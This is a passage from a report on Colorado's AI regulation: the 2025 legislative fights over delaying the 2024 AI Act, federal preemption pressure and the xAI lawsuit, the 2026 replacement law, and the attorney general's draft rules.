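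Zokaie and Titone then used the amendments to run out the clock. Zokaie moved to change the report to show that the bill had lost, and the House rejected the motion 18 to 46. FastDemocracy's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025) lists Rutinel among the 18, and even Duran, who had been trying to hurry the bill through. The Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2025) shows another amendment failing 12 to 52 at 11:52 p.m. Titone was still talking about the next amendment at 11:59.

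By then House leaders risked losing more than a dozen other bills that were awaiting final votes. Speaker Julie McCluskie later explained that if the House had adjourned even a minute after midnight, it would have ended its business for the session. Duran interrupted Titone and had the remaining work carried over to Wednesday. Senate Bill 25-322 had missed its deadline and died. House Republicans protested the next day that leaders had subjected Titone to "a hostile eviction", and the House voted 63 to 1 to print the protest in its journal.

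Forty-six members had voted to keep the bill alive, so Titone was in the minority. But at least 16 of them had not supported Duran's motion to end debate, and without their votes Duran could not stop Titone from using up the time.

### The August special session

Polis called legislators back on August 21, mainly to fill a $750 million budget gap caused by federal tax changes, and put the AI law on the agenda. That day a coalition that wanted the law paused wrote to the governor and legislators. The letter, TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), supported protecting people from biased AI but called for rules that were "clear, practical, and focused on real risks". Rodriguez thought a special session was the wrong place to revise the law. He told The Colorado Sun (2025) that he had been ready to negotiate all summer so that legislators could act when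 the 2026 session began.

Members introduced competing bills. Lindstedt and Representative Michael Carter, an Aurora Democrat, had industry backing for theirs, which relied on the state's general consumer protection law. It let the attorney general sue a developer or deployer whose use of AI violated that law, according to a Colorado General Assembly summary. Weinberg, who had served on the task force, wanted to postpone the Act until August 2027 and limit consequential decisions to employment and public safety. His bill would have dropped housing, lending and health care, according to the General Assembly's summary.

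Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 25B-004, with Titone as a lead House sponsor. By Sunday night, August 24, he believed he had a deal. According to a Colorado Newsline report in the Alamosa Citizen, it would have simplified disclosures, given consumers a right to correct information about themselves, and changed how liability was divided between developers and deployers. The deal fell apart by Monday morning, mainly over liability.

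The division mattered because the company that uses an AI system often did not build it. If the Denver retailer's scoring software penalized long careers, the retailer might have been unable to see or fix the flaw, and would not want to pay for it alone. The developer would not want to be liable for how hundreds of customers set their cutoffs or used the scores. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised in 2024 to move regulation away from small deployers and toward developers. That could ease the burden on businesses that buy AI software, but it gave developers more reason to object.

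Rodriguez told the Senate that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together, but that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". Business was less united than he suggested. Furman, the head of the Colorado Chamber, thanked Rodriguez for giving companies more time "instead of pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process".

On Monday afternoon Rodriguez replaced the text of his bill with a delay until June 30, 2026. A House committee had also reduced the Lindstedt and Carter bill to a delay until October 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Report*.

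Titone took her name off Senate Bill 25B-004 that night. "I'm not going to support kicking the can down the road," she said. The next day's House calendar (Colorado General Assembly, 2025) lists Jennifer Bacon, a Denver Democrat, as the only House sponsor. Titone urged colleagues to vote no and blamed the large technology companies, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. The companies "do not want compromise, they do not want any liability," she said.

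She also said the companies did not want to negotiate, which was an exaggeration. They had taken part in days of talks, and some in the industry had accepted Sunday's tentative deal. Titone herself had complained that they wanted too much influence over the drafting. Her point about liability is better supported, since Rodriguez gave the same account of why the deal failed.

Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance answered that the proposal "fell short" and that the state could now write "clearer, more practical rules". Morris Saunders said the extra time would allow work on solutions to protect consumers, jobs and the state's competitiveness. In these statements, neither said who should pay when a system discriminates. Carter defended the delay as the only option left, according to The Colorado Sun, and said legislators needed "some breathing room" to get the law right.

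The House passed the delay 48 to 14 on August 26, with Democrats casting all but two of the votes against it, and the Senate passed it 29 to 3. Polis signed it two days later, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado’s AI Act*. The new date was only 11 weeks later than the one Titone had proposed in May, but it fell after the 2026 session, so legislators would have the whole session to rewrite the law.

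Despite her anger, Titone thought the August talks had brought the two sides closer to a deal than ever. In *The cost of delaying Colorado's AI Act*, a podcast with Quinlan (2025), she described pressure from companies including Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce to oppose the bill. She urged states to adopt uniform AI rules because the federal government had not acted.

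## Federal pressure and the 2026 law that replaced the Act

While Titone was urging states to adopt the same AI rules, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. They failed twice in 2025. President Trump then singled out Colorado's law in ordering his administration to challenge state AI laws in court and use federal funding to pressure the states that had them.

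### Federal preemption and the failed moratorium

Under the Supremacy Clause of the U.S. Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called federal preemption. Congress can state in a law that it preempts state rules, or a court can infer preemption because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, preemption is not automatic, and companies have to keep obeying a state law until a court strikes it down.

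In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget and tax bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A second attempt, in the annual defense bill, also failed.

That May, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that Governor Polis supported the moratorium, according to Westword's *States Will Keep Pushing AI Laws Despite Trump’s Efforts to Stop Them*. The moratorium would have removed state rules without creating the single federal law he had asked for when he signed the Colorado AI Act. By December, he still wanted a national framework but was encouraged that Colorado could get its own law right in 2026, Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* reported.

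The case for one national rule is strong. A developer usually sells the same system in every state. If each legislature defines a high-risk decision differently, the developer must either adapt to each state's law or follow the strictest one everywhere. If it follows the strictest, that state's legislators in effect set rules for people in other states, who cannot vote them out. A large company can pay lawyers to handle these differences more easily than a startup can. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, warned of a "patchwork that would be very hard for innovation". Colorado's plan to pass a matching law with Connecticut failed, which partly supports the argument.

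Titone also wanted uniform rules, but she disagreed with the moratorium's supporters about what states should do until Congress wrote some. Inconsistent state laws are a good reason for Congress to pass a law, but a weaker reason to leave people without protection until it does. Liz Larson, a Democratic state senator in South Dakota, co-wrote a letter against preemption that 280 state legislators from both parties signed. She called it "just irresponsible" to wipe out the states' work without offering a federal alternative.

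### Trump's order and Titone's answer

Trump signed his executive order on December 11, 2025. He wrote that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. The order gave federal officials several tools:

- The U.S. attorney general was to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- The secretary of commerce was to identify "onerous" state laws and set out when a state could lose certain federal broadband funds because of them.
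- Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were to look at overriding state rules under their existing powers.
- White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

Titone called the order "just a bunch of hot air" and said Colorado would carry on "unless there is an actual preemption in federal law". She said in KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025) that Congress can pass laws that override what states do, but that "an executive order is not law".

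She was right, and the law firm Ropes & Gray reached the same conclusion. It added that Congress had twice declined to preempt state AI laws, which makes it harder to argue that existing federal law already does so. The firm also doubted some of the order's legal theories. For example, the Supreme Court had recently held that a state law is not invalid merely because it has effects outside the state.

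But Titone also said the order "doesn't have any teeth", which was wrong. The Justice Department can sue a state on constitutional grounds without relying on the order as law, and the threat to withhold broadband money could lead legislators to repeal a law that no court has ruled against. Attorney General Weiser took the threat seriously enough to write to congressional leaders before Trump signed the order. He called withholding the funds unlawful and promised to fight it in court, although he repeated that the Act had "much room for improvement".

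### The xAI lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court to block the Act. In its complaint, xAI (2026) described the law as an attempt to "embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems, in violation of the First Amendment. The company also brought claims under the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection clauses. It pointed out that the Act's definition of discrimination excluded efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026).

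The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. It argued that companies facing liability for unequal results would adjust their systems by race or sex until the disparities disappeared, and that this would itself be discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said the Act would force companies to make products that promote "a radical, far left worldview".

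The Act did not require equal results, and it covered only discrimination that was already illegal. The Denver retailer in the earlier example could have stopped its software from penalizing long careers without setting a quota for older applicants. Still, the department had a point, because a cautious company might find it easiest to show reasonable care by equalizing results across groups. xAI's free-speech argument seems to fit the answers of a chatbot such as its own Grok better than a score on a job application. The court has not ruled on any of these claims.

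On the day the Justice Department joined the case, the department, xAI and Weiser jointly asked the court to put it on hold. Legislators might soon replace the Act, and Weiser did not intend to enforce either the Act or its replacement until he had finished writing rules for it, StateScoop (2026) reported.

Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives xAI 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. Weiser cannot investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order protects every company, not only xAI, and covers any replacement law passed in the same session. The 2026 law can therefore take effect on January 1, 2027, without companies facing state penalties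 for violations in its first weeks or months.

A lawsuit does not by itself stop a state from enforcing its law. The Colorado suit did because Weiser consented, and as of mid-November its docket showed no activity since April except the withdrawal of a lawyer. Minnesota, by contrast, fought back when xAI sued in July 2026 over the state's ban on AI "nudification" tools. A federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). xAI has appealed.

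### The governor's working group and Senate Bill 26-189

Polis had meanwhile convened a working group on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The group brought together technology companies, other businesses, labor, consumer advocates and lawyers, and held some of its meetings in private. It published a draft bill in March 2026. xAI had not yet sued, so the lawsuit could not have influenced the draft, but Trump's order had been in place for three months.

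Rodriguez introduced the proposal as Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, 12 days before the session ended. *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the bill was virtually identical to the group's draft except for companies' right to fix, or "cure", an alleged violation. The draft gave them up to 90 days. Rodriguez called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card", cut the period to 60 days and made the right expire in 2030.

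The House passed the bill 57 to 6 on May 9, the Senate gave it final approval 34 to 1 on May 12, and Polis signed it two days later. The replacement took 11 days, even less time than the original Act, but this time the two sides had already negotiated the text. That left legislators little room to change it. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, a member of the working group, warned them that amendments "may disrupt the balance and compromise" the group had reached.

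Rodriguez was unhappy with his own bill. He told a Senate committee that it was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements", though after the final vote he was more philosophical, saying that "everybody lost and everybody won". He blamed the "massive amounts of money" technology companies had spent on the issue and the Trump administration's different approach to AI. Lobbying is probably only part of the explanation, since Polis and Weiser had wanted to narrow the Act from the start.

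Business groups were pleased with the law. KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* quotes Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association calling it "a more balanced path forward." Kjersten Forseth, speaking for a coalition of labor and consumer groups, called it "a good first step" and was encouraged that there was now a way to hold developers accountable for discrimination.

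Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted yes but said the bill did "nowhere near enough" to protect people from systems that even their makers may not understand. He wanted individuals to be able to sue under the law and promised to bring the issue back to the legislature.

### How the two laws compare

The 2024 Act would have required companies to look for discrimination and try to prevent it. The 2026 law mostly requires companies to tell people that a system influenced a decision and to let them challenge the result. The table sets out the main differences, based on the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) and the bill's text as of May 6.

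| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| **When it applies** | The AI output assists in the decision and could change it | The output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| **Preventing discrimination** | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | No such duty, but existing discrimination law still applies |
| **Developer's documents** | Uses, training data, limitations, and testing for discrimination | Uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for human review |
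| **Deployer's checks** | Risk program and yearly impact assessment | Neither, but the deployer must keep records for three years |
| **Reporting discrimination** | To the attorney general within 90 days | No duty in the official summary |
| **Notice before a decision** | Notice to the person, with a description of the system | Clear notice, which can be a prominent link or posting |
| **After an adverse decision** | Main reasons, correction of data, and an appeal | Description of the system's role within 30 days, correction of data, and human review |
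| **Enforcement** | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix violations until 2030 |

The new law also drops legal services from the list of consequential decisions. Under the May 6 text, a developer had to give documents to a deployer only if the developer had marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for such decisions. The software industry had asked for a similar limit on the Act in 2024.

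The 2026 law is firmer on liability. If someone sues for discrimination under existing law, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed. A contract cannot shift liability under Colorado's anti-discrimination act from one to the other, according to the Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). A large developer therefore cannot use a contract to make a small customer pay for the developer's mistakes. The August 2025 deal had failed because of disagreement over liability.

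### What changes for the rejected job applicant

The 52-year-old applicant who scored 58 would still have some protection under the new law, which would apply because her score kept recruiters from reading her application. The retailer could tell applicants about the system through a link near the application form. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it would have to describe the score's role and explain how to get more information, including the developer's name and the sources of her data. She could correct a misread date, as under the 2024 Act.

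She could also ask for a human review, and the new law may give her a better one. The 2024 Act set no standard for the reviewer. The bill, as the Senate amended it on May 6, required the reviewer to have training and the authority to overturn the decision, to look at the underlying evidence, and not to simply defer to the system.

The new law does much less about her larger problem, which was that the software penalized long careers. The retailer would no longer have to check each year whether it was rejecting older applicants at a higher rate. The developer would have to disclose risks it knew about but would not have to test for them. The applicant might win her own review while the software went on rejecting others like her, unless someone voluntarily looked for the pattern.

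At the signing, Senate President James Coleman, one of the bill's sponsors, told a story of hidden bias that closely resembles Titone's example of a system that favors people named Jared. He had applied for a job and heard nothing, then applied again two weeks later "as James, not Rashad" and got it, CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported. Under the law Polis signed that day, an applicant like Coleman would be told that software had helped reject him, but no one would have to check whether his name was the reason.

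### Titone's part in the replacement

Titone was not a prime sponsor of the 2026 law. Its prime sponsors were Rodriguez and Coleman in the Senate and Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon in the House. The signed act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), names Titone directly after Duran and Bacon, ahead of an alphabetical list of other supporters. Her name was already there in the General Assembly's May 6 version, before the bill reached the House.

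This probably explains why *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), on the online bill tracker Bill Sponsor, groups her with the main sponsors. It does the same with Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican whose name appeared equally early. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) more accurately lists both as cosponsors.

On May 8, Titone seconded the motion in the House Appropriations Committee to send SB26-189 to the full House and voted with the 10 to 1 majority in favor, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). She voted for the bill on the House floor the next day.

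Titone does not appear to have publicly explained why she supported the 2026 law. Her position had changed since August 2025, when she took her name off a bill that only delayed the Act. The 2026 law removed most of the Act's duties and delayed the start by another six months. The liability rules may have been part of her reason. In December she had told KUNC that the law needed to assign blame properly, whether to a developer that had trained a system badly or to a deployer that had misused it, and the 2026 law gives courts a way to do that.

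In the same interview she said she planned to sponsor a bill in 2026 that would make developers tell deployers more about how they built and trained their systems. She does not seem to have introduced it. Her name is on a technology bill from that session, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-185* (2026), but it deals with the security of the state's own computer systems. The 2026 law that replaced the Act requires developers to share some of the information she had in mind but, unlike the Act, does not require them to explain how they tested for discrimination.

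### The attorney general's rules

The 2026 law left important details to Weiser, who has until January 1, 2027 to adopt rules on what companies must tell people after an adverse decision. His office published a first draft on August 11, 2026, and a revised draft on October 6, then held a hearing on October 26. The drafts also cover a separate new law on chatbots.

Much of the argument is about when a system "materially influences" a decision, since the law applies only if it does. Under the October draft, the state would presume material influence if the system's output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed the output, and the decision matched it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer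 might reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the company can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer did. Without the presumption, a rejected applicant would often have to prove how the recruiter reached the decision.

The Chamber also opposed a rule that would let people see the score a system gave them, saying that disclosure could help competitors or fraudsters work out how the system operates. Under the rule, the Denver applicant would learn that she had scored 58. The draft would let her demand corrections only to the facts behind the score, not to the score itself.

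Consumer groups thought the rules were too lenient. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility", EPIC reported.

Businesses from several industries asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Weiser's office kept the January date but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw noted that this statement does not bind the office and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. The federal court's order already protects companies more firmly, although they must still comply with the law. How long that protection lasts depends partly on when Weiser's office adopts the rules, because xAI then has 28 days to seek an injunction.
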